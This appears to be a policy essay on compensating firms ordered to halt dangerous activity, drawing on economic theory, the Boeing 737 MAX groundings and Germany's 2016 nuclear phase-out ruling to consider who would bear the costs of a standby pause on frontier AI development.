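# Compensation for firms ordered to halt, and what it implies for an AI pause

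## Who bears the cost when an industry is ordered to stop

Governments sometimes order a company, or a whole industry, to stop work that has turned out to be dangerous or destructive. In 2019 aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and Germany passed a law in 2011 that set closing dates for its nuclear power stations. Each of these orders cost somebody a great deal of money. Compensation, meaning money or an equivalent benefit given to someone for a loss the halt causes, moves some of that cost to another party but does not eliminate it. An aircraft parked for a year has earned nothing, whoever pays for it. A government that halted the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to decide who pays.

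### Losers and payers

The obvious loser is the halted firm, a company that a public order bars from some or all of its business. It loses sales, and it may own plant that it can't use for anything else. Its customers can't use the product as they had planned, and its suppliers lose orders. Workers lose wages, and sometimes no other employer in town will pay for their skills. Investors lose when the share price falls, though the loss may be minor for an investor with fifty other holdings. A company can also be both a halted firm and the customer of one, as when the grounding of an airliner stops an airline from flying it and the maker from delivering it.

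When an industry is ordered to stop, the party at fault pays for the losses if a contract or a court requires it. An insurer pays if someone bought cover beforehand, and taxpayers pay if a legislature chooses to provide compensation or a constitution requires it. Very often nobody pays, and whoever suffered the loss bears it. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) points out that American courts nearly always require payment when the government seizes property, but rarely when it only restricts what the owner may do with it. German constitutional law distinguishes between the two in its own way.

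Besides paying firms, lawmakers can exempt existing operations from a new rule (grandfathering), delay the rule, or phase it in. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, treats these as roughly equivalent to money, since any exemption or delay helps a firm as much as some sum of money would. But when the product is hazardous, an exempted firm keeps making it while a firm that takes the money stops, so Kaplow ranks cash first, grandfathering second, and delay third.

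### Compliance and legitimacy

People who want halted firms to be compensated usually make one of two claims. One is that compensation encourages firms to comply, which includes reporting the danger and not evading the halt. A farmer who expects to lose a herd without compensation has a reason not to report a sick animal. Similarly, Miceli and Segerson describe the risk that American landowners who face uncompensated wildlife restrictions will fell timber early so that it never becomes protected habitat, or conceal that a rare species lives on their land.

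If compensation makes people more likely to obey a halt, those who are paid should comply more than those who are not. For example, farmers should report more disease where compensation per animal is higher, and there should be less illegal fishing where a closure comes with an income. If unpaid firms obey just as fully, or paid ones cheat anyway, the claim fails for that kind of halt. The claim can't be tested on halts that firms can't break in secret, such as the grounding of a jet, because an airline's obedience doesn't show whether payment matters.

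The other claim is about legitimacy, meaning that those bound by the halt and the public accept the halt and the way its costs are distributed as rightful. Evidence for this claim would include owners dropping lawsuits, protests dying down after an offer of payment, or surveys in which the offer changes people's answers. It would count against the claim if people took the money and kept protesting, or if unpaid people accepted the order without much fuss. A settled lawsuit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can accept a good price and still think the order was wrong.

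Payment can fail even when it is generous. In 2022 the Dutch government, which wanted to halve nitrogen emissions, offered to buy out dairy farmers for more than the full value of their farms, backed by a €24.3 billion transition fund. The programme was voluntary but met nationwide protests, even though 40% of Dutch farmers had said in an earlier poll that they would give up the business for the right compensation. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025), which recounts the episode, also reports surveys of about 7,500 Americans. A quarter of the workers surveyed would refuse to stop working even on the same pay, and respondents were more willing to take the money from their former employer than from the government. So who pays seems to matter as well as how much, at least when the question is hypothetical.

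### Michelman's rule

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about when a government should pay for the losses it causes, mostly with land in mind. In an earlier survey, Miceli and Segerson call Michelman's *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967) perhaps the most influential article in the field. Michelman compares three quantities, all in dollars.

Efficiency gains (E) are what the winners would pay to have the measure, minus what the losers would demand for agreeing to it. Demoralization costs (D) arise when the government does not pay. They include the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel on learning that no compensation is coming, and also the future production that society loses because those people, and onlookers who fear similar treatment, invest less or turn to unrest. Settlement costs (S) arise when the government does pay. They cover the time, effort and resources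 it takes to reach settlements good enough to prevent the demoralization. The rule is then:

- Go ahead with the measure only if E > min(D, S).
- Having gone ahead, pay if S < D, and leave the loss where it fell if D < S.

Settlement costs (S) are the costs of working out who gets how much. They exclude the compensation itself, which is only a transfer. Suppose a halt has efficiency gains of 50, demoralization costs (D) of 20 and settlement costs of 5. The government should halt the industry and pay, because S is lower than D. But if every supplier, dealer and nearby café also has a claim that officials cannot easily tell apart from the firm's own, Michelman counts the cost of settling those claims too, and S might rise to 30. The government should then halt the industry without paying. If D and S were both above 50, it should leave the industry alone.

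Michelman argues that a loss by government order demoralizes people more than a loss by earthquake because they can live with random misfortune and insure against it, but stay on edge when they think a majority may be deliberately picking on them. The claim to payment is therefore strongest where the injury is distinct and easy to measure, and where the policy's benefit is in doubt, since paying then helps to show that the policy isn't a disguised transfer from one group to another.

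The weak point is D, which Michelman did not measure. He said only that current practice implies this picture of human behaviour, not that the picture is true. It is also unclear whether it applies to closures ordered for safety. Other manufacturers have more to worry about when a regulator closes a safe plant because public opinion has turned than when it closes one for poisoning its neighbours, since in the second case they may conclude only that they should not poison theirs.

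### The overinvestment argument

Michelman's rule starts from a loss that is already apparent. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, studied how the prospect of payment affects an owner's decisions beforehand. They analysed land that the government acquires by eminent domain, its power to buy without the owner's consent. They found that full compensation is inefficient and zero compensation is efficient, provided the government's decision to take the land does not depend on how the owner uses it.

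Promising compensation can encourage firms to make investments that aren't worth making, because they no longer bear the loss if a halt makes those investments worthless. Take a project that costs 80 and returns 100 if there is no halt. If there is a 30% chance of a halt, in which case it returns nothing, its expected return is 0.7 × 100 = 70. That is less than 80, so the project isn't worth building, and a firm that expects no compensation won't build it. If the government promises to pay the firm the 100 it would lose in a halt, the firm receives 100 whatever happens, expects a profit of 20, and builds. Taxpayers expect to pay 0.3 × 100 = 30. The country is therefore 10 worse off on average, which is the difference between the project's cost and its expected return.

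Less generous promises can also lead the firm to build. A refund of the 80 spent gives the firm an expected 70 + 24 = 94, so it still builds. The firm stays away only if compensation is below a third of the lost 100, because 70 + 0.3 × 33.3 is about 80. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss.

If the chance of a halt in the example were 10%, the expected return would be 90 and the firm should build. Compensation would then change only who bears the loss. The argument is therefore strongest where firms can see that a halt is fairly likely, and weak where the danger surprises everybody.

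Miceli and Segerson (1998) explain in *Takings* that compensation distorts the decision to invest when it grows with the investment. A lump sum that stays the same however much the owner has built avoids this distortion. The firm in the example would collect it whether it built or not, and so would not build. A related proposal is to pay what the property would have been worth at the efficient level of investment, though a court would then have to work out what that level was.

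The proviso about the government's decision matters because owners may respond to how officials choose. If officials are less likely to take valuable property, an owner who expects no compensation may build more to make the property too expensive to take. Blume and colleagues find that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient in that situation. They make a further exception for "fiscal illusion", where a government counts only the costs in its own budget. Such a government treats a halt without compensation as free and orders too many, so requiring it to pay compensation restrains it.

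Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes even the basic result. In that paper's model, the landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires, and the compensation rule has no effect on investment. That situation is quite different from one in which a regulator halts an industry against its wishes.

### Kaplow against relief, Trebilcock for it

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the case against compensation beyond land to all changes in law. He argued that, for an investor, the risk of a legal change is much like the risk of a market change. People mostly have to manage market risk themselves, by buying insurance or diversifying their holdings, and he saw no good reason to treat legal risk differently. He later compared compensation to flood relief. People who know that the state will rebuild their houses build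 too many on the flood plain, and a manufacturer that will be compensated if regulators ban its product has too little reason to check whether the product is safe.

*Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow, 1989) responds to the objection that some people who lose money cannot bear the risk without compensation. In its formal model, investors can buy insurance at a fair price, and the best level of government relief is zero, even where insurers cannot observe what their customers do. Investors ignore whatever part of the loss the government will cover. An insurer charges for the extra risk this creates or limits the cover, but the state in the model does neither.

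This argument is persuasive for a large company with scattered shareholders, the case Kaplow himself stresses. It is much less persuasive for a welder or a fisher, who has one trade and can't diversify. It also depends on an insurance market that may not exist for the halt in question. Kaplow adds that the deterrent effect of non-payment is mostly good only if the halted activity was harmful, since a firm that fears the loss of a useful product will make too little of it. He also says investors have to believe the policy, because a government that vows never to pay and then always does will teach everyone to expect payment. In 2003 he attributed some of the stronger readings of his 1986 article to "excessive exuberance or carelessness on my part".

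Michael Trebilcock, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, argues in *The political economy of policy transitions* that almost any reform leaves losers, who block it if nobody deals with them. Many of them invested because the old policy encouraged them to. He complains that economists tend to document how inefficient a policy is and then assume that politicians will drop it. His leading example is the British act of 1833 that abolished slavery in many of the colonies. Parliament granted the plantation owners £20 million, almost 40% of the national budget, and at first freed only children under six. The rest became "apprentices", who were to be freed in two stages, in 1838 and 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because the owners had strong support in the House of Lords. The act also shows that a politically effective payment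 can go to the wrong party, since the money went to the slaveholders and not to the people they had enslaved.

Kaplow had considered this line of argument and raised two difficulties. Money can buy off opposition to bad reforms as easily as to good ones, particularly if only the influential losers get any. And an industry that expects compensation when its privileges end will lobby harder to get them in the first place. Neither point really refutes Trebilcock, who is asking which reforms can pass, not which would be best if they did. But his argument does depend on reformers needing the losers' support. A regulator who already has the power to ground an aircraft doesn't need it, but payment might make the difference when a legislature needs votes to create a new power.

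Voters also have to accept the payment. In *Buy-in for Buyouts*, Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023) ran three surveys with a total of 6,000 American respondents. One question put coal's damage to health at $309 billion a year and proposed closing the coal plants in return for $80 billion in compensation. Excluding neutral answers, 61% were in favour. Support was about 0.7 points higher on an eleven-point scale when the text named coal workers, rather than the coal industry, as the recipients. Respondents' top-ranked objection was that industries that harm society do not deserve the money. They ranked moral hazard, economists' main worry, lower. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024) found a similar limit among nearly 600 people in Boston. Offering compensation raised support for new market-rate housing near their homes but not for affordable housing, perhaps because affordable housing provokes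 feelings that money does not change.

Arel-Bundock and Pelc also asked what should happen if, after the coal plants had closed, a new government stopped the payments two years into a five-year schedule. Of those who took a side, 43% approved of breaking the promise, and supporters of the phase-out were more likely to approve than its opponents. Something similar happened in Alberta, where the provincial government pledged in 2016 to help coal workers with money from a carbon tax. A newly elected party then scrapped the tax, which put the workers' money in doubt. Firms and workers who expect such reversals will discount whatever a government offers, so Arel-Bundock and Pelc suggest paying more of the money at the start.

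### A standby AI pause

A standby AI pause is a halt to frontier AI development, or work on the most capable AI models, whose rules and powers a government prepares in advance and uses only if a set condition is met, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. Until then, developers keep investing while knowing that a halt may come, like the firm in the example above. An advance promise of compensation would set who gets paid, for what and how much, while developers were still deciding how much to build. If it covered their losses in full, it would encourage the spending that a pause would waste. With no promise at all, developers and their investors would have good reason to fight the law that set up the pause. A lump sum would in theory avoid encouraging that spending, but the developer that had built the most would have the largest unpaid loss, and so the strongest motive to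 lobby against the law.

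## Boeing and the airlines during the 737 MAX groundings

When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the company at fault paid for a large part of the losses. Boeing compensated the airlines that were forbidden to fly the aircraft, and it received no compensation from any government.

The MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software that relied on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. European regulators followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, on condition that airlines install new software and retrain their pilots. The European Union and Canada let the aircraft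 fly again early in 2021.

### Who lost money

The orders applied to the airlines, which had to park jets they had already bought or leased and cancel planned flights. They also stopped Boeing from delivering new jets, which hurt because airlines pay most of the price on delivery. An analyst quoted in *Boeing Facing a ‘Defining Moment’, says CEO* (Boucher, 2019) said airlines have paid 25% to 30% of the list price by then. Boeing (2020) reported delivering 380 commercial aircraft in 2019, down from 806 the year before. Its commercial aircraft division went from an operating profit of $7.8 billion to a loss of $6.7 billion.

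Boeing kept building the MAX for most of 2019 and parked the new jets. It stopped production in January 2020, restarted slowly in May, and still had about 425 undelivered jets at the end of that year. *In the wake of Boeing's historic loss* (Catchpole, 2020) put the company's total MAX costs at about $18 billion by January 2020. Compensation for customers made up less than half of that. Most of the rest came from factories running below the production rate they were designed for, or not running at all.

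### What Boeing paid its customers

Boeing (2019) gave its first estimate of compensation for the airlines on 18 July, four months after the grounding. It expected to provide $5.6 billion, or $4.9 billion after tax, over several years and in "various forms of economic value". In January 2020 it added $2.6 billion before tax. Aviation Week put the charges for all of 2019 at $8.3 billion after insurance.

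Some of this money came indirectly from taxpayers and, probably, insurers. Boeing expected tax relief to reduce the cost of the July charge from $5.6 billion to about $4.4 billion by the end of the year, a saving of roughly $1.2 billion. This was the ordinary tax treatment of a business expense, not compensation for the halt, but it still reduced what the US Treasury collected. Insurers probably contributed about half a billion dollars, since Boeing's liability to customers grew by almost $8.8 billion in 2019 while its charges net of insurance were $8.3 billion.

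The table shows how that liability changed through the end of 2023, in millions of dollars. Later figures include the costs of a second grounding.

| Year | Change in estimated liability | "Payments made" | Concessions in kind | Still owed at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +8,759 | 1,237 | 133 | 7,389 |
| 2020 | +498 | 2,188 | 162 | 5,537 |
| 2021 | −14 | 2,535 | 48 | 2,940 |
| 2022 | −16 | 1,031 | 29 | 1,864 |
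| 2023 | −27 | 449 | 61 | 1,327 |
| Total | 9,200 | 7,440 | 433 | |

Boeing had therefore settled about $7.9 billion of a $9.2 billion bill within five years. How much of that was cash is less clear. At the end of 2020, Boeing owed $5.5 billion. It expected to settle $2.3 billion through lower prices on delivery, $0.6 billion in cash and $0.1 billion through other concessions. It was still negotiating the form of the remaining $2.5 billion. It planned to pay only $0.3 billion of the cash in 2021. Yet Boeing's 2022 annual report lists $2.5 billion of "payments made" for 2021 and just $48 million of concessions in kind. The "payments" must have included substantial price reductions, unless the unfinished negotiations produced an improbable amount of cash.

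Several analysts had expected higher costs. In January 2020, David Strauss of Barclays, quoted by Catchpole, calculated that customer concessions would reach $18 billion, about twice what Boeing eventually recorded for the 2019 grounding. The pandemic may explain part of the difference. From the spring of 2020, airlines were parking aircraft they were free to fly, so a missing MAX cost them much less than it had the summer before.

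### Why credits suit the seller

A credit is money that the customer can spend only with the seller, and a discount on an aircraft already on order works similarly. Suppose Boeing owes an airline $100 million. If it pays in cash, it loses $100 million immediately, and the airline can spend the money on an Airbus. If it instead cuts $5 million from the price of each of the airline's next 20 jets, delivered at four a year, it gives up nothing today and $20 million a year for five years. At 8% interest, those discounts are worth about $80 million today. To be fully compensated this way, the airline would need about $125 million in discounts.

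The airline also collects the full amount only if it takes all 20 jets. This condition mattered to Boeing because long delays gave some customers the right to cancel their orders and reclaim their deposits, and many had reason to cancel during the pandemic.

Airlines had reasons to accept discounts on future aircraft instead of cash. Only Boeing and Airbus make large jets in quantity, and both had years of orders to fill, so a customer that left Boeing would have had to wait behind Airbus's existing customers. For an airline that still planned to take Boeing aircraft, a later discount was worth nearly as much as cash. It was worth far less to an airline that had no orders with Boeing or needed cash sooner.

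### Southwest's losses

Southwest Airlines was the largest operator of the MAX, with 34 in its fleet when the grounding began. In December 2019 it projected that the grounding would reduce its operating income for the year by $830 million. It had just reached a confidential agreement with Boeing that covered part of the damage, and it said it would share about $125 million with its staff.

The $125 million staff payment was about 15% of the projected $830 million loss. If employees would ordinarily have received around that share of profits, the payment restored roughly what the grounding had cost them in profit-sharing, and the shareholders' part of the loss was the other $705 million, before tax. Boeing would have had to pay the full $830 million to cover both groups' losses. The agreement was confidential and partial, so outsiders could not tell how far short of that amount it fell.

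Readers could not find the answer in Southwest's profits either. The airline planned to record most of the compensation as a lower purchase price for its aircraft, which reduces the depreciation it charges each year. Under that method, $100 million of compensation for jets with a 25-year life adds about $4 million a year to reported profit. The loss appeared in the 2019 accounts, but most of the benefit would be spread over the following decades.

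### The 2024 grounding

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a two-month-old Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 16,000 feet over Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Alaska parked its 65 MAX 9s that night, and the next day the FAA ordered US airlines to ground the type. Most of the planes were flying again within about a month.

Boeing settled much faster this time. David Calhoun, its chief executive, told analysts that month that the accident was Boeing's fault (Catchpole, 2024). By April, Alaska had received $160 million in cash and expected more, according to *Boeing Compensates Airlines for 737 MAX Groundings* (Brooks, 2024). United Airlines, which operated 79 MAX 9s and estimated its loss at about $200 million, accepted credits towards future aircraft. The credits can't be compared directly with that loss, because the terms of the agreement were confidential and it also covered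 late deliveries of a larger model, the MAX 10.

Boeing paid Alaska about $2.5 million in cash for each grounded aircraft. United lost about the same amount per aircraft, which suggests that Alaska's payment was close to its actual loss. United had nearly 500 Boeing jets on order, so it could easily use credits. Alaska had 132 on order, enough to use credits too, but the accident had happened on one of its own flights, with passengers on board, which probably strengthened its case for cash.

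Boeing recorded a charge of $443 million, after insurance, for customers disrupted by this grounding (Boeing, 2024). According to its *2024 annual report*, the company still owed MAX customers $641 million at the end of the year, nearly six years after the first grounding began. Of the amount already agreed, it expected to pay only $124 million in cash, with most of the rest to come off the price of new aircraft.

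### The criminal settlement

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that it had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case, and eventually drop it, if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and improved its compliance programme. The total consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $500 million for the families of those who died, and $1.77 billion for airlines harmed by the grounding.

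The airlines' share, $1.77 billion, was about 70% of the total, but it added little or nothing to what they could already expect. Boeing had set aside the full amount in earlier quarters, and the agreement gave it credit for payments it had already made. Only the other $743.6 million was a new expense. The settlement did turn part of the airlines' commercial negotiation with Boeing into an obligation with a deadline, since Boeing had to finish paying before the agreement expired.

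LOT, the Polish national carrier, and the Czech airline Smartwings were not satisfied with that, and joined relatives of the dead in asking the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals for the remedies that federal law gives to crime victims. The court turned them down for the time being in an opinion by Judge Higginson (2023). According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the petitioners could try again later, and the judges told the trial court to uphold victims' rights at every stage.

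The door plug blew out two days before the deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, and in May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached it. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In 2025 the department offered to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the money covered fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. The $1.1 billion included no new money for airlines.

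Relatives urged O'Connor not to dismiss the case and to appoint a special prosecutor, but he dismissed it on 6 November 2025. The Fifth Circuit (2026) held on 31 March that the Justice Department had not violated the families' rights. By late May the court had also refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

The relatives objected more to the lack of accountability than to the amount of money. They had never opposed the grounding, so their long fight isn't evidence that the halt was illegitimate. But it shows that people can still think the party at fault has escaped judgment after it pays compensation, even when a court has approved the outcome.

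### Suppliers, workers and an airline without orders

Boeing's compensation went mainly to customers. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the MAX's fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020 when Boeing stopped production. The following month Boeing agreed to pay Spirit $225 million, but $155 million of that was advance payment for future work and Spirit had to repay another $10 million. Boeing agreed to this to keep in business a supplier it could not replace. The laid-off workers had no comparable leverage, and the agreement didn't restore their wages. When Boeing announced the stoppage, it said it would not lay off its own 737 workers at that point, though it later cut many thousands of jobs because of the pandemic.

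After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, by contrast, BP set up a fund for rig workers idled by the government's drilling ban.

Pilots also had a claim, since many are paid by the flight hour and the grounding reduced the number of flights. The union representing Southwest's pilots sued Boeing in October 2019 for more than $100 million in lost pay. The pilots had no purchase contract with Boeing, so the union alleged that the company had misled it about the aircraft. The case was still at a preliminary stage in June 2025, when the Texas Supreme Court held that federal labour law did not bar the claims. Southwest's profit-sharing payment was separate and went to employees generally.

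LOT also sued Boeing in Seattle in 2021, seeking at least $250 million. It had leased its MAX jets from other companies, so Boeing had no future sale to LOT to discount. A lawsuit was one of the few ways LOT could put pressure on Boeing.

Boeing's contracts may have protected even direct customers less than the size of its bill suggests. Its standard sale terms, which several airlines have disclosed in securities filings, exclude liability for a customer's lost revenue and profits. A customer could try to get around the exclusion by alleging fraud, as LOT did. Boeing's wish to keep selling aircraft to these airlines was therefore probably as important a reason for its payments as its fault or its contracts.

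### Payment and compliance

Boeing's payments do not appear to be why the airlines obeyed the grounding. The airlines could not have broken it in secret, and they parked their aircraft in March 2019, before Boeing gave its first estimate of compensation in July and Southwest reached its partial agreement in December. In 2024, Alaska grounded its jets before the FAA ordered it to and before anyone had discussed money. Airlines also have strong reasons of their own not to fly aircraft that might be unsafe, because they need passengers to be willing to board.

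Airlines may have expected compensation from the start, which could have made them less inclined to lobby for an early return to service. There is no comparison group for testing this, because every MAX operator faced the same order and nearly all had some prospect of payment from Boeing. A test would require a similar grounding in which airlines could not expect payment because the manufacturer was bankrupt or blameless.

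Payment by the party at fault may have more influence on the decision to report a danger. A manufacturer has a good reason to make its aircraft safe if it knows it will owe its customers billions should regulators ground them. But once a defect exists, the same liability gives it a reason to keep quiet. The prosecutors' central allegation was that Boeing had concealed information from the regulator before the crashes. The prospect of a huge bill was not enough to ensure candour, though one case can't show that fear of liability caused the concealment, particularly as Boeing also wanted to spare its customers expensive pilot training.

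If the government had covered Boeing's losses, the company would have had less reason to hide the problem. But it would also have had less reason to prevent it, which is the moral hazard Kaplow warned about.

### Who would be the airlines in an AI pause?

The nearest equivalent to an airline would be a company that builds its own product on a developer's AI model, such as a firm selling legal or programming software. A standby AI pause would halt the development of new frontier models, but these companies could normally keep using the models they had, like an airline waiting for a late delivery. If the danger lay in a model already on sale and regulators withdrew it, they would be more like Southwest, which had to park 34 jets.

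AI companies' customers would probably recover little under their contracts. Leading AI companies' standard business terms have generally excluded lost profits and capped the supplier's liability at around a year's fees. Commercial contracts also often excuse a supplier that a government order prevents from performing. And most customers pay for access to whatever models are available, rather than ordering a particular future model for delivery on a set date, so they could not easily claim that it was late.

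Boeing's terms also excluded lost profits, but it still provided billions in compensation because its customers had large orders and it wanted to keep them. The biggest buyers of AI might have similar bargaining power. A developer could offer them credits for future use, which would cost it little if it had idle computing capacity during the pause. Small customers that pay month by month would have little bargaining power. A developer might also be unable to pay. Boeing's debt rose from $27 billion to $64 billion in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and lenders might be less generous to a company that the government had just stopped from improving its main product.

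Fault would also be harder to assign in an AI pause. The MAX groundings stopped one manufacturer's aircraft because of defects in those aircraft, and Airbus kept delivering. A general AI pause triggered by one developer's test result would stop its competitors as well, as though regulators had grounded every Airbus because of a fault in a Boeing. The competitors' customers would have no claim against their own suppliers, who had done nothing wrong. They might seek compensation from the developer whose model failed the test, but that developer may have followed every rule and reported the danger promptly. A law that made it pay for everyone's losses would give the next developer a strong reason not to run the test.

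## The 2016 German ruling on the nuclear phase-out

Germany set closing dates for its nuclear power stations in 2011 in response to an accident in Japan, although a safety review had found no comparable danger at the German plants. It therefore had no company at fault to cover the losses, whereas the maker of the defective aircraft had paid much of the bill for the MAX groundings. Three of the four big operators, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down acts of parliament. They argued that the state had expropriated them and owed them compensation. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law but required parliament to repair two defects.

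### Three laws in nine years

Germany's 1959 Atomic Energy Act originally set no time limit on operating licences and generally required compensation if the state revoked one. The government elected in 1998 wanted to end nuclear power and negotiated with the operators, partly to avoid lawsuits over compensation. They reached an agreement in June 2000, which parliament made law in 2002.

The agreement gave each plant an allowance, a fixed amount of electricity that it could still generate before it had to close. According to the full German text of the ruling, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), the negotiators took the years a plant had left out of a standard 32, multiplied them by its average annual output in its five best years of the 1990s, and added 5.5%. Krümmel, a plant near Hamburg that started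 up in March 1984, had just over 16 years left at the beginning of 2000. Its allowance was 158 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), or about 9.7 TWh for each remaining year. Both sides assumed that an operator would recover its investment and make a reasonable profit within 32 years.

The 2002 law allocated allowances totalling 2,623 TWh, with no expiry date. A plant that stood idle for repairs could use the rest of its allowance later, and its owner could also transfer the allowance to another reactor, usually a newer one. RWE received 107 TWh for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that no longer ran. It had operated for only 13 months when a court annulled one of its permits in 1988, and RWE had sued the state of Rhineland-Palatinate for damages. RWE dropped the suit and its application for a new licence in exchange for the allowance, which it could use at other plants.

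A different government took office in 2009 and described nuclear energy as a "bridging technology" that the country needed for longer. In 2010 parliament gave plants that had started up by 1980 another eight years and newer plants another 14, an average of about 12, by adding 1,804 TWh to their allowances. The Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, voted for the extension on 28 October, and the law took effect in December.

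On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Five days later Germany's federal environment ministry told state regulators to shut the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. The order became known as the moratorium, and operators challenged it in separate lawsuits.

The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of 12 nuclear experts, reported in May that a tsunami of that kind was practically impossible in Germany. It also found that German plants had sturdier power supplies than Fukushima's. A second commission, which the government had set up to consider the ethics of energy supply, wrote that Fukushima had changed how people perceived nuclear risk but not the risk itself. It still recommended closing all the plants within a decade.

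The new law took effect on 6 August 2011. It cancelled the 2010 allowances, closed eight plants immediately and gave the other nine closing dates between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022. The 2002 allowances remained in force, but a plant now had to close on its date even if it hadn't used its full allowance.

### Why the closures were not expropriation

In German law, expropriation means that the state acquires property for itself or for someone else. The state must pay compensation, and the law that orders the expropriation must include rules for it. The 2011 law had no such rules, so it would have been unconstitutional, whatever its purpose, if the closures had counted as expropriation.

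The judges found that the companies had not been expropriated, because they still owned the land, the buildings and the reactors. They had lost the use of them, but under German law a restriction on use is not expropriation, even if it leaves the property nearly worthless. E.ON argued that its licences and allowances were property in their own right. The judges disagreed, holding that a licence is only the state's permission to do something dangerous. An allowance determined how much an owner could use a reactor and was worthless without one, so the constitution protected it as part of the owner's right to use the plant, but not as separate property that the state could expropriate.

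The court also found that neither the state nor anyone else had acquired anything. When parliament cancelled 1,804 TWh of allowances, no public utility gained the right to generate that electricity. If the government had transferred Krümmel to a state company that kept it running, that would have been expropriation, and the state would have had to pay the owners.

E.ON objected that an owner loses just as much whether the state keeps the property or abolishes it, and that the constitution does not mention acquisition. The judges admitted that neither the text nor its drafting history settled the matter, and that the court's earlier rulings had differed. They kept the acquisition requirement mainly because the German constitution now protects so many things as property, including shares, patents, copyrights and even a tenant's possession of a flat. Parliament needs room to adjust such rights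 without having to treat the change as a compulsory purchase.

They added that when the state abolishes property it doesn't want for itself, there is usually something wrong with the property, as with the proceeds of crime or banned breeds of dog. In their view, it matters whether the public wants to use a thing or be rid of it, even if it feels the same to the owner.

This explains why payment is automatic when the state acquires property but not when it closes a plant. But a government can still close plants without paying from its own budget, so the economists' worry about fiscal illusion remains. A different rule, which applies to restrictions that go too far, provides some protection against this.

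### When a restriction needs a settlement provision

A law that restricts the use of property does not normally require compensation, but it must be proportionate. German judges check whether the law has a legitimate aim, whether it can advance that aim, and whether a milder measure would work as well. They then weigh the burden on the owner against the benefit to the public. The law must also treat owners equally and respect their legitimate expectations, meaning the reliance on existing law that courts protect when the law changes.

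The public interest may justify a restriction on property in general, even though the restriction is too harsh on particular owners. Parliament can then keep it constitutional by adding a settlement provision, which eases the burden on those owners through money, extra time or an exemption. The judges regard money as the exception. Parliament should first try to make the restriction bearable through exemptions or transition periods, because the constitution protects an owner's continued possession and use of property, not only its value. Owners who think a restriction is excessive must challenge it in court and can't simply accept it and claim compensation.

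For hazardous products, Kaplow ranked compensation above longer operation, the reverse of the German ranking. The German approach suits an owner who would rather run a plant than be paid for it, but it exposes the neighbours to the risk for longer. In the nuclear case, the judges did not insist on this approach and left parliament free to offer money instead of longer operation, because the whole purpose of the law was to end nuclear power sooner.

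The judges also said it matters how far the owners are responsible for the reasons behind a restriction. An operator that had neglected its reactor's safety would presumably have had a weaker case than one forced to close because of an accident in Japan.

### No payment for the 2010 extension

Most of the electricity allowances the companies lost came from the 2010 extension. Its 1,804 TWh was almost twice what remained of the 2002 allowances when the extension took effect. The judges accepted that this loss was very large, but held that parliament could impose it without compensation.

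One reason was that nuclear power stations supply the public with electricity but also carry a risk of extreme damage, and nobody had solved the disposal of their waste. Because such property does little for any individual's personal freedom and affects the public so much, the judges gave parliament unusually wide latitude to regulate it.

Another factor was that the companies had gained the extra allowances through a decision about energy and climate policy. Parliament had not granted them as a return on the companies' investments, or because it thought the 2002 lifetimes were unfair. The companies had also had little time to reorganise their business around the extension, since the law appeared in the official gazette on 13 December 2010 and the moratorium followed in March 2011.

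The companies complained that parliament had contradicted itself. In 2010 it had judged the plants safe enough to run for another 12 years on average, and a few months later it changed its mind without new evidence of danger. The judges more or less conceded that there was no new evidence, but they did not think parliament needed any. A nuclear accident is extremely unlikely but could be enormously destructive. The judges treated how much of this risk to accept as a political question, and held that elected politicians may respond when an event makes people more afraid. Closing the plants earlier would also reduce an already known risk, regardless of what Fukushima had revealed.

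The judges declined to say how far this argument goes. A serious restriction still needs weighty reasons, based on dangers that people can realistically recognise. A wish to follow public opinion will often not be enough to justify a sudden change of policy that destroys legally protected investments. A parliament that closed a harmless industry because voters had turned against it could not expect the same treatment.

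### Relief for RWE and Vattenfall

The companies' claims over the 2002 allowances were much more successful. The closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall with more allowance than their remaining plants could use before they had to shut, while E.ON and the fourth operator, EnBW, had more capacity than they needed to use theirs. The table gives the projections the judges relied on.

| Company | Position under the closing dates | Shortfall as share of its 2002 allowance | Shortfall as share of what it had left at the end of 2010 |
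|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | About 46 TWh short | About 30% | About 66% |
| RWE | 36 to 42 TWh short | 5% to 6% | 19% to 22% |
| E.ON | More than 35 TWh spare | None | None |
| EnBW | At least 9 TWh spare | None | None |

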